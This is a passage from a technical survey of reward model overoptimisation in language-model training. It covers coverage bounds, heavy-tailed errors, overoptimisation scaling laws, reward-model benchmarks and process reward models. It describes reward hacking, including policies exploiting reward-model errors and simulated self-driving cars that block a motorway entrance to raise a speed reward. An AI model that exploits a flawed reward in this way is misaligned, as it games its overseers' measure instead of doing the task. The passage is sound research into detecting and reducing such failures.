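The full theorem has two more terms to cover the difference between a score measured in training and the true objective. One is sampling error, which shrinks as the developer tests more prompts and responses. The other comes from the common practice of clipping extreme log-probability ratios when estimating the KL penalty. Testing more prompts doesn't reduce the coverage term, so even a very precise measurement of the average score can still be wrong.

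### Separating prompts from responses

Prompt shift and response shift both raise C, and Tang and colleagues separate them. For each pair, w is the ratio of the new to the old prompt probability times the ratio of the new to the old response probability given that prompt. This leads to

C ≤ C_prompt × C_gen.

C_prompt is the square root of the average squared prompt ratio over the labelled prompts. C_gen is the largest value the same calculation gives when applied to the responses to a single prompt.

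If contract law makes up 10% of the labelled prompts and 50% of the new ones, the prompt ratios are 5 for law and 5/9 for everything else. The mean squared ratio over the labelled prompts is 25/9, so C_prompt is its square root, 5/3. If the generator also produces the overscored kind of response half the time on every prompt, C_gen is 5.025, and multiplying the two factors gives a C of about 8.4. A moderate change of prompts therefore increases the effect of an existing response shift on C.

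The split is pessimistic because it uses the worst prompt. A generator that has changed its answers to only one prompt in a thousand gets the same C_gen as one that has changed its answers to every prompt by that much. The split still helps with diagnosis, because training the generator changes C_gen but not C_prompt. C_gen measures distance from the generator that supplied the annotators' comparisons, which may not be the reference model in the current run.

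### Why low training error can coexist with high regret

Regret is the loss of quality, measured as the difference between the best achievable value of the true objective and the value that the chosen generator achieves. A gap between the learned and true objectives can exist without regret. If the overscored responses in the example had a true reward of 0.6, like all the others, their scores would be too high but users would get equally good answers.

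The coverage bound also limits regret if it applies to both π_r, the policy that the reward model scores highest, and π*, the policy with the highest true reward. Because π_r scores at least as high as π*, it can be truly worse only if the reward model overestimates π_r, underestimates π*, or both, and the regret is at most the sum of the sizes of these two errors. The training data for a frozen reward model therefore needs to cover both the outputs that optimisation produces and the outputs that the developer wants.

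A smaller training error guarantees little without good coverage. Suppose only one response in a million is of the overscored kind. The root-mean-square error falls to 0.0005, and a test on held-out pairs would almost never include such a response. Under the KL-regularised objective, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the overscored kind by exp(0.2/β), where 0.2 is its score advantage. At β = 0.02 it makes up about 2% of the output, and at β = 0.01 about 99.8%, which lowers the average true reward to almost 0.3. These figures describe the optimum of the objective, which better optimisation approaches more closely. An actual training run might never sample an overscored response and so never learn to produce one.

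*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for a small neural network that learns the reward from samples. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, and the true reward depends on only one hidden direction in them. The network first learns this direction, then fits the shape of the reward along it. The researchers evaluate the network by the true reward of the resulting policy, because the exponential in the optimal policy can magnify mild errors wherever the reward is high.

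The paper proposes weighting the training examples by exp(y/β), where y is the observed reward, so that training penalises errors most on the outputs the policy will favour. Even with this weighting, β has a limited useful range. A lower β concentrates the policy on better outputs, but it also increases the harm from whatever the network has failed to learn. The range is smaller when the weights come from a frozen proxy reward instead of observed rewards, since the proxy's mistakes affect both the fit and the weighting. The theory covers Gaussian inputs and polynomial rewards, so it doesn't give a safe β for a language model.

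### Heavy-tailed errors and small KL divergence

Developers usually limit KL divergence rather than chi-squared divergence, and the two can differ greatly. When the reference model supplied the reward model's training responses and the prompts are unchanged, KL is at most 2 log C. A large KL therefore implies a large C, but C can also be large when KL is small, because a generator can make very rare responses many times more common while leaving nearly all its output unchanged.

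How much harm optimisation does depends on how extreme the reward errors can be. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the score as true utility plus error and compare heavy-tailed with light-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, and light-tailed otherwise. They prove that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, a policy can do this without being any better than the reference model.

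Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference model, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time raises the average error by about 15, at a KL of about 0.15. A second policy that produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses raises the average error by the same amount. Its KL is only about 0.0024, but its C is about 3,160, compared with about 316 for the first policy. The second policy behaves like the reference model 99.99% of the time, so true quality hardly changes.

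With a light tail, such as a chance of e^(−t) for errors above t, the same two policies would raise the average error by about 10, and each would have a KL of about 10. Extreme errors are then so rare that making them common raises the KL by about as much as it raises the average error.

Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It can happen only when scores have no practical upper limit. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a KL of 0.0024 can change their average by at most about 0.035. Bounding the scores therefore prevents this outcome, but bounded scores can misrepresent a goal that is itself heavy-tailed, such as a trading agent's profit.

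The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one of 1.4 billion parameters and one of 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal, which indicates a light tail. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens did not clearly show whether the tail was heavy. A search for strings with extreme scores found one at 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A generator that produced this string 1% of the time would raise the average by only 0.02, at a KL of more than 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and both models are small, but the results suggest that heavy tails were not the main problem for reward models of that generation.

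Light-tailed error alone doesn't make a KL penalty sufficient. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit when utility is unbounded and the error is light-tailed and independent of utility. Independence means that a response's error can't be predicted from how good the response is. They think real reward models violate this condition. Style bias supports their view, since a reward model that gives elaborate answers higher scores makes its largest errors on elaborate wrong ones.

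### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, KL has a simple formula. Rank calibration turns each response's score into a percentile u, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if no two responses tie. The highest of n independent percentiles has density n·u^(n−1), as *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. KL is the average of the log of this density over the selected responses. The average of log u is −1/n, so

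KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 1.84 for n = 16. It grows slowly, to about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000.

When ties are possible, the formula is an upper bound on the KL. Breaking ties with a random number makes the formula exact for the response and the number together, and discarding the number afterwards cannot raise the KL. The bound can be loose. In the example with 1% overscored responses, best-of-69 selects an overscored response about half the time. The formula gives 3.25, but the true KL is only 1.61 because all the other responses tie and best-of-n chooses among them at random.

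### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how true quality changes with KL. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They set aside a tenth for testing and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised generators from the GPT-3 family against these smaller models and recorded the scores from both the smaller models and the gold model.

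With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold reward, measured from the starting generator's average:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL·log d)

The coefficients are fitted to the data, and the two βs are unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective. In both formulas, α determines the initial gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α_bon/(2β_bon) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α_bon = 1 and β_bon = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL of 4 and about 147 samples. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α_RL/β_RL − 1). Its formula can't be right near d = 0, where the slope is infinite.

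If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective raises the average score by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), where β is again the coefficient on the KL penalty. The score gain is therefore √2·σ·d. If true quality rises with the score, it should also increase in proportion to d at first.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. With larger reward models, the gold reward declined later and more gently. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. The researchers tested only two generator sizes, and size made little difference to overoptimisation. The 6-billion-parameter generator gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the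 same KL.

KL was a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL to reach the same gold reward, partly because training can change a generator in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had a similar effect to stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Researchers later studied this problem in work on limiting the generator's movement.

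Gao and colleagues also used the curve to estimate how much gold reward a developer loses by keeping the reward model frozen. If the developer instead retrains it k times at equal distances during optimisation, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward rises by β_RL·d·log k. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k, because the distances between retrainings become too short for the formula to hold.

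Later work supports the general shape of the curve better than the exact formulas. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. This can be a peak, as in overoptimisation, or a trough, where quality falls before it improves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) stresses that the curve and its peak must depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. A KL limit that suits a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons could be far too loose for one trained on 5,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* studies overoptimisation in direct preference optimisation and related methods.

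The 2022 results do not account for any difference between the gold scores and what people want, so real overoptimisation could start earlier than the curves suggest.

### Is overoptimisation just distribution shift?

A common explanation of the decline is that optimisation pushes the generator into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores become unreliable. Gao and colleagues favour this view. They first consider a reward model whose score is the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected gold reward, but the expected gold reward rises by less than the score (half as much if the variances are equal). Noise of this kind makes the score too high but can't make quality fall. Since quality did fall, they attribute most of the decline to the shift away from the training data. Their example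 is a reward model that continues to reward length after extra length has stopped helping.

This argument depends on the noise being independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the reward model makes errors only on ordinary responses. True quality V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Where V lies between −1 and 1, as it does for 68% of responses, the score has normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. For the remaining responses, which are unusually good or unusually bad, the score is exactly right. The reward model is therefore unbiased at every level of quality and has light-tailed errors.

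Selecting on this score still causes overoptimisation. Keeping only responses that score above 1 gives an average true quality of about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers the average to 0.57, and raising it to 4 lowers it to 0.32. Truly excellent responses are rare, while mediocre ones are common and sometimes have a large positive error, so a high threshold mostly selects lucky mediocre responses. (Kwa and colleagues state that quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises. Direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the better of the mediocre responses need less luck, but quality still peaks and then falls.)

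Overoptimisation can therefore happen without unfamiliar text, because errors in the best-covered region are enough to cause it. It always involves distribution shift in a weaker sense, since any optimisation changes how often responses occur. This raises C above 1 even if every response is of a kind that annotators saw many times. The coverage bound assumes that every new output had some chance of appearing in the training data, and it still allows large errors.

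The experiments don't show how much each cause contributed in 2022. Gao and colleagues found that using four times as much training data improved results substantially, but training four times on the same data made no difference. The extra comparisons could have reduced errors on common responses or included more rare ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality were dependent, but acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. In an online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a commenter writing as one of its researchers agreed that only part of the noise effect can be cleanly separated from the rest.

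An experimenter could separate the causes by optimising against a frozen reward model, collecting gold labels for the highest-scoring outputs, and grouping those outputs by how closely they resemble the training data. If the familiar-looking outputs were overscored as badly as the unfamiliar ones, a detector of unfamiliar text would give little protection. A developer relying on a frozen reward model would then also have to check the true quality of the top-scoring responses, including those that look ordinary.

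## When the reward model and the generator have different origins

A reward model that works well for one generator can work badly for another. Developers who download a reward model often choose it by its score on a public benchmark, which is the same whichever generator they plan to train. The score predicts performance much better for some uses of the reward model than for others.

### Benchmark scores, selection and training

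In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor to RewardBench and tested whether scores on it predict how useful a reward model is in practice. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. In the first five, a reward model passes an item if it gives the highest score to the one correct response among four, so random guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that they were in a reward model's training data. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

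To test selection, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on example answers, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven test sets covering mathematics, code, factual recall and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected a best response. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87, but only one, fairly weak generator was used for this figure. They also tried stronger generators, but too many of the 16 responses were correct for the choice of reward model to matter much.

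The training experiment used 17 reward models to train the same generator with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Before PPO, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A sister model trained on the same preference data with direct preference optimisation averaged 60.3.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
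|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (9 models) | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (3 deliberately bad models) | Tulu, with flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (3 models) | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B (2 models) | Skywork only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

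(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The benchmark identified the reward models that were bad enough to harm training, but it was little help in choosing among the rest. Among the nine that matched the generator in both base model and data, the one with the lowest benchmark score (49.8) led to a PPO result of 60.2, and the one with the highest (68.7) led to 59.8. The three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and made the best selections, but PPO with them improved the generator by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the matched reward models. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, produced gains of 2.9 and 4.4 points. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and the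 original RewardBench.

The experiment tested only closely related models, because all 17 reward models use the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) as the generator. PPO is complicated to implement with two tokenizers. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. A reward model from an unrelated family might do worse still, or the result could be peculiar to this pair. Only five of the 17 were mismatched, and all were tested on one generator. The Skywork comparison also changes more than the prompts, since the Skywork dataset has 80,000 pairs against Tulu's 270,000, and the Tulu data include responses generated by Tulu 3 SFT.

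### Score variance and the speed of learning

The Llama-based reward models were evidently good at ranking the generator's initial responses, since they selected better ones than any other reward model did. But training moves the generator away from those responses and, unlike best-of-n, depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse the effect of these gaps in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one generator's responses to a prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses, so it is low when the generator's usual responses all get similar scores.

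A simple case shows why low variance slows learning. Suppose a policy has one adjustable number θ_y for each response y, and the probability π(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y). Let R be the average score. Increasing θ_y slightly changes R at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − R).

The length of the gradient is the square root of the sum of the squares of these rates. Since π(y)² is never larger than π(y), that sum is at most the average of (r(y) − R)², which is the reward variance. The gradient's length is therefore at most the standard deviation of the scores.

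If a policy gives two responses equal probability and their scores are 1 and 0, the two rates are 0.25 and −0.25. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the rates are 0.005 and −0.005. The ranking is the same in both cases, but training starts 50 times more slowly with the closer scores.

Razin and colleagues extend this to language models, where the same weights determine the probabilities of all responses. They prove that low reward variance also keeps the initially small gradient from growing quickly. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. Cutting V to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's scores. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training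 only approximates.

Variance also depends on the generator. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to answers that show their working and 0.1 to all others. For a generator that shows its working half the time, the variance is 0.16. For one that does so once in 10,000 answers, it is about 0.00006, and training will barely change the generator. A second reward model could show the opposite pattern. Razin and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of reward models, each trains some generators much faster than the other does. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, provided the inaccurate one gives a much higher score to a single good response. Both proofs cover only policies with a separate number for each response, as in the derivation above.

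Their main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter generator from the Pythia family, with ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five reward models, all starting from the generator's weights. These models differed only in the share of training prompts, from 0% to 100%, for which the two compared responses came from the generator instead of an existing dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores without changing the ranking, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance. They put all the scores on a common scale, since multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without separating the responses any better.

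The sixth reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. The increase in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.28 with accuracy on the generator's own responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow, and Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy need not be negatively related to progress in general.

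In the first few passes, even training directly on the gold reward (variance 0.256) raised it more slowly than training on one of the learned reward models, whose variances ranged from 0.314 to 0.630. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall. Training on more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. Variance therefore matters more than accuracy in short runs, but less in long ones.

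High reward variance alone doesn't ensure the largest increase in gold reward. In a further experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 generators with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model with the lowest score, built on Gemma 2B, had the highest variance for every generator. It produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but not in the gold reward. The best reward model varied by generator. These pairings cross model families, unlike those of Malik and colleagues, but the reward models also differ in size, training data and method, so the experiment can't show how much their origin mattered.

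### Learned rewards that fail to train a new policy

A reward model can also depend on the course of training that produced it. In robotics and games, researchers often train a reward model and a policy together. The policy acts, a person compares samples of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the policy trains on the new scores. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether good behaviour by the resulting policy means that the reward model has captured the task. They froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from random weights. They call the original policy the sampler and the new one the relearner.

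In one environment, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The researchers used the true reward to simulate human comparisons. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. Across 50 relearning runs per setting, more sampler training made the samplers better but the relearners worse.

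McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happens because a well-trained sampler soon runs well, so nearly all the comparisons are between good runs. The resulting reward model has seen few examples of the clumsy movements that a new policy starts with, and little of the transition from bad to good, so it gives poor guidance there. In terms of the coverage bound, its data cover the policy that training should end with but not the earlier policies it has to pass through. They did not test this explanation directly, and they saw no significant increase in failures with more sampler training in their simpler environments.

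Averaging five separately trained reward models did help in one of those environments, a grid with two rooms where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Samplers mostly stayed in the inner room, so a single reward model had little data on the outer room and sometimes gave high scores to squares there. A relearner could head for those squares and earn almost no true reward. Averaging lowered these mistaken high scores because the models rarely made the same mistake, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging made almost no difference to the samplers themselves, so an evaluation based only on them would have missed the benefit.

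A retest with a different kind of reward function gave better results. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a hand-written reward function and learn a correction to add to it. In their traffic simulation, the hand-written function rewards a high average speed, and the self-driving cars learn to block a motorway entrance so that no other vehicles can merge. They learn the correction from comparisons between the current policy's behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy. The training loss discourages changes where the hand-written function already ranks a pair correctly. Where it ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one.

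The researchers then trained new policies from scratch on the repaired rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. In all three simulations, the new policies were near-optimal over three random seeds. Training for more steps than the repair used did not harm the traffic policy and improved the pandemic policy, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for about as many steps as the repair used.

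The retest shows that relearning failures are avoidable in some settings, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. The environments differ, and a written rule may give sensible scores to behaviour that nobody compared, while there is no particular reason to expect this of a network trained from scratch. Both groups simulated the human preferences. The lesson for language models is indirect, because a new generator starts from fluent text, not random movements. The closest parallel is a reward model that is updated alongside one generator until its recent comparisons contain only polished answers, then frozen and used on a weaker generator whose mistakes were rare in its training data.

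### Reward models that overrate particular generators

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, compare reward models with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The site summarises the votes as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of votes for model O against model R:

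P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)).

A reward model implies a share of its own, P_RM, which is the average Bradley-Terry probability it gives to O's responses over many prompts. The mismatch degree measures the gap between the two shares:

mismatch degree = |P_RM − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

Zhu and colleagues used five reward models to score many generators' responses to 805 prompts. Average scores generally rose with the generators' Elo ratings, but some generators scored far too high for their rating. The most extreme was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with SimPO, a relative of direct preference optimisation. Its Elo rating was 1216 and GPT-4o-mini's was 1273, so people should prefer it to GPT-4o-mini about 42% of the time. A reward model from the Skywork series preferred it about 79% of the time, which corresponds to a mismatch degree of 0.639. The other four reward models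 had mismatch degrees of 0.162 to 0.554 on this pair.

When Zhu and colleagues scored 228 generators, many small models trained on preferences ranked near the top. The researchers suspect that common training methods or shared datasets are responsible. A generator trained on preference data similar to the reward model's would have picked up whatever features those data reward, including spurious ones.

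Malik and colleagues found a milder effect of origin. They had reward models rank eight generators' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models built on each base model family ranked that family's responses slightly higher than the other reward models did. The effect held when they separated the reward models by training data.

A reward model can overrate a generator without harming its training. If the reward model added the same amount to every response from that generator, the addition would cancel when responses to the same prompt are compared, like the free constant in Bradley-Terry scores. The addition would matter when a developer ranks different generators or builds preference pairs from two of them. Overrating harms training if the extra score depends on features that the generator can produce more of. The Skywork model's choices between the Gemma model and GPT-4o-mini provide some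 evidence of this, since emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the chosen responses as in the rejected ones.

The correction first finds the offset that, added to all the overrated generator's scores, makes the reward model's implied share match the Elo prediction. If every score difference were the same, moving from 79% to 42% would take an offset of about −1.65. The researchers then relabel 20,000 pairs using the shifted scores and train the reward model on them. This training changes the reward model's weights, so the correction is an alternative to keeping the model frozen.

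For the Skywork model, the correction lowered the mismatch degree from 0.639 to 0.03 and raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 69.9% to 71.5%, with a 5.2-point gain on chat prompts. Training on the same pairs without the shift gave 70.0% accuracy, so the extra data did not cause the gain. Fine-tuning on 55,000 real Arena votes lowered accuracy to 60.4% and left the mismatch degree at 0.459. Across pairs of generators and reward models, improvement tended to be larger where the initial mismatch was larger, and the reward model with the lowest mismatch became slightly less accurate.

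Zhu and colleagues also used the original and corrected reward models to choose preference pairs for direct preference optimisation of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator. On one measure of instruction following, the generator's score rose from 72.1% to 72.3% with the original reward model and to 74.5% with the corrected one. They did not test the correction in reinforcement learning, where the generator writes new responses throughout training.

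Elo ratings are an imperfect standard, because voters have their own style preferences and their prompts may differ from a developer's. The correction can also overshoot. After relabelling, emojis were less common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, at a ratio of 0.61, though an emoji doesn't indicate whether an answer is good or bad. Generative reward models can show the mismatch too. In a small test with 1,000 prompts, one trained on preference data had a mismatch degree of 0.525, while the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.07 and 0.104. The test compared the Gemma model with DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of DeepSeek-R1, so a shared origin may have contributed to DeepSeek-R1's result.

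### Which explanations the evidence separates

The PPO results could arise because the reward model and generator share internal representations, because their data match, or because the training settings happen to suit some reward models better than others.

The evidence for an effect of the base model is fairly good. Some of the 17 reward models differ only in this respect, with the same data, learning rate and number of passes. On the Tulu data, those built on Tulu 3 SFT led to PPO results of 59.5 and 60.3, and the one built on Llama Instruct led to 56.4. On the combined data, the results were 60.4 for Tulu and 54.5 and 55.8 for Llama. Changing the base model therefore cost about 3 to 6 points, while repeated runs with the same recipe differed by about 1 point. The match does not have to be exact, since reward models built on a later stage of Tulu 3 did just as well. (Verifiers that check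 solutions step by step are a separate case, because a shared model family might also mean shared mistakes.)

This doesn't establish that shared representations are the cause. Changing the base model may also change the reward variance, the reward model's preference for particular styles, and the errors that appear once training changes the generator. Malik and colleagues did not report reward variances for their 17 models, so it's unclear whether the Llama-based ones scored Tulu's responses too similarly or rewarded the wrong changes. The training curves could help distinguish these possibilities. The reward model's score would rise slowly if variance were too low, but would rise quickly without any improvement on the tasks if the generator were exploiting errors.

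The PPO comparison is weak evidence about the effect of matching data. With the base model and training settings held fixed, using only Skywork data lowered performance by 1 to 2 points, which is close to the variation between runs. Razin and colleagues provide better evidence, because their five reward models had the same starting weights and prompts. Raising the share of the generator's own responses from 0% to 100% doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on such responses from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on the existing dataset from 76.2% to 63.0%. Matching responses therefore has an effect of its own, but no comparable experiment isolates the effect of matching prompts.

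Training settings are the least explored. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. They kept the learning rate fixed at 3 × 10⁻⁷. A higher learning rate or a longer run should narrow the gap if low variance is the problem, but could widen it if the generator is exploiting the reward model's errors.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to train a reward model from their own generator's lineage, using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading that model. A developer who can't train a new reward model can still test the frozen one before a full run. They can score several of the generator's responses to each training prompt to measure the variance of the scores, and check the reward model's rankings against a small set of new labels. SEAM, which measures how well a reward model and a policy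 fit together, is a related test for individual prompts.

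## Step-level reward models and verifiers applied to another generator

Many of the labels used to train process reward models depend on a generator. To label a step, developers have a generator complete the partial solution many times and count how often it succeeds. The label therefore describes the generator as well as the step, so a process reward model that has learned its labels perfectly can still be wrong about a new generator. Preference labels don't have this dependence, because they record which of two responses a person liked, and that stays true whichever model wrote them.

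### Labels that estimate one generator's chance of success

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, used a typical procedure to label solution steps. A generator wrote 15 solutions to each mathematics problem, then 16 completions from every step of each solution. The researchers compared the completions' final answers with the answer key. This produced about 1.5 million step labels for each of two generators.

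A prefix is the part of a solution written so far. Let q_A(c) be the probability that generator A finishes prefix c correctly. If K of N completions from A succeed, K/N estimates q_A(c). With 16 completions and a true probability of 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of 0.1. More completions reduce this noise, but the estimate still converges on q_A(c), not on the success rate of any other generator.

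Suppose a prefix stops just before a difficult integral. Generator A, which supplied the labels, completes the solution correctly 80% of the time from there, while generator B, which the developer has deployed, does so only 30% of the time. A reward model that outputs 0.8 predicts A's success rate exactly, but its score is 0.5 too high for B.

This dependence on the generator matters most when the scores decide which unfinished solution to continue. If A finishes a second prefix 70% of the time and B finishes it 60% of the time, the reward model scores the first prefix higher, but B would do better with the second. Once a solution is complete, whether its answer is right no longer depends on which generator wrote it. The dependence can still affect best-of-n, because developers often score a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step, which may come early.

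The size of the mismatch also depends on how the developer converts counts into labels. A soft label is the share p of completions that succeed. A hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues use a formula that lies between the two:

label = (1/η) log(1 − p + p·e^η).

This is β times the log of the normalising sum from the KL-regularised objective, where the sum is over completions of the prefix and η = 1/β. The labels are soft when η is small and approach hard labels as η grows. The labels for the prefix with the integral would be as follows.

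| Label | From A | From B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| η = 2 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| η = 10 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Hard, 16 completions | almost always 1 | 1 in 99.7% of cases | almost none |

Harder labels depend less on the generator here, but they also give less information about how promising a step is. They still depend on the generator for prefixes that one generator almost never completes correctly. A generator with a 1% success rate has only a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that η of 1 or 2 worked best on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 15 worked best on the easier school problems of GSM8K. They compared these values on the generator that had supplied the labels, so the results don't show which value transfers best to another generator.

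### Prediction error and generator mismatch

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the total error into two parts. For a reward model r, a labelling generator A and a deployed generator B,

r(c) − q_B(c) = [r(c) − q_A(c)] + [q_A(c) − q_B(c)].

The first bracket is prediction error, and the second is the mismatch between generators. The equation is an identity, since it only subtracts q_A(c) and adds it back, but it shows which remedies can work. More labels from A can reduce the first bracket but don't affect the second. The earlier coverage bound doesn't capture the second bracket because it assumes a single true reward. Here the true reward changes with the generator, so the mismatch is a form of task shift.

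Qiao and colleagues studied prediction error and mismatch separately in a reward model for mathematics problems with images. They isolated prediction error by keeping the original labelling procedure. On new problems from a dataset that had supplied training data, the errors centred on zero with some spread. On a geometry dataset left out of training, the errors were substantially larger. They then introduced mismatch by replacing the success rates with those of InternVL2.5-2B, a weaker generator, which completed each prefix 16 times. The reward model's scores were now too high on average, on both a familiar and an unfamiliar dataset.

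The bias was larger on the unfamiliar dataset, but prediction error probably also contributed there, so that doesn't mean mismatch is worse on unfamiliar problems. Separating the two effects would require completions of the same prefixes from both generators.

### A correction that relies on disagreement

Qiao and colleagues propose a correction called BayesianPRM, which uses several scoring layers on one shared language model. Each layer gives its own estimate r_m of the success probability. The final score is a weighted average of these estimates, with weights set in two stages.

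The first stage gives more weight to layers whose estimates better explain the observed counts. If 8 of 16 completions succeed, that count is about 36 times as likely under an estimate of 0.5 as under an estimate of 0.8. New prefixes come without counts, so a small network learns from held-out labels to predict which layers are reliable. The second stage shifts weight toward low estimates by multiplying each layer's weight by exp(−r_m/β₂), where r_m is the layer's estimate, and rescaling the weights to sum to one. A smaller β₂ makes the shift stronger. If three layers estimate 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with equal weights, their average is 0.7. With β₂ = 0.2, the corrected score is about 0.58.

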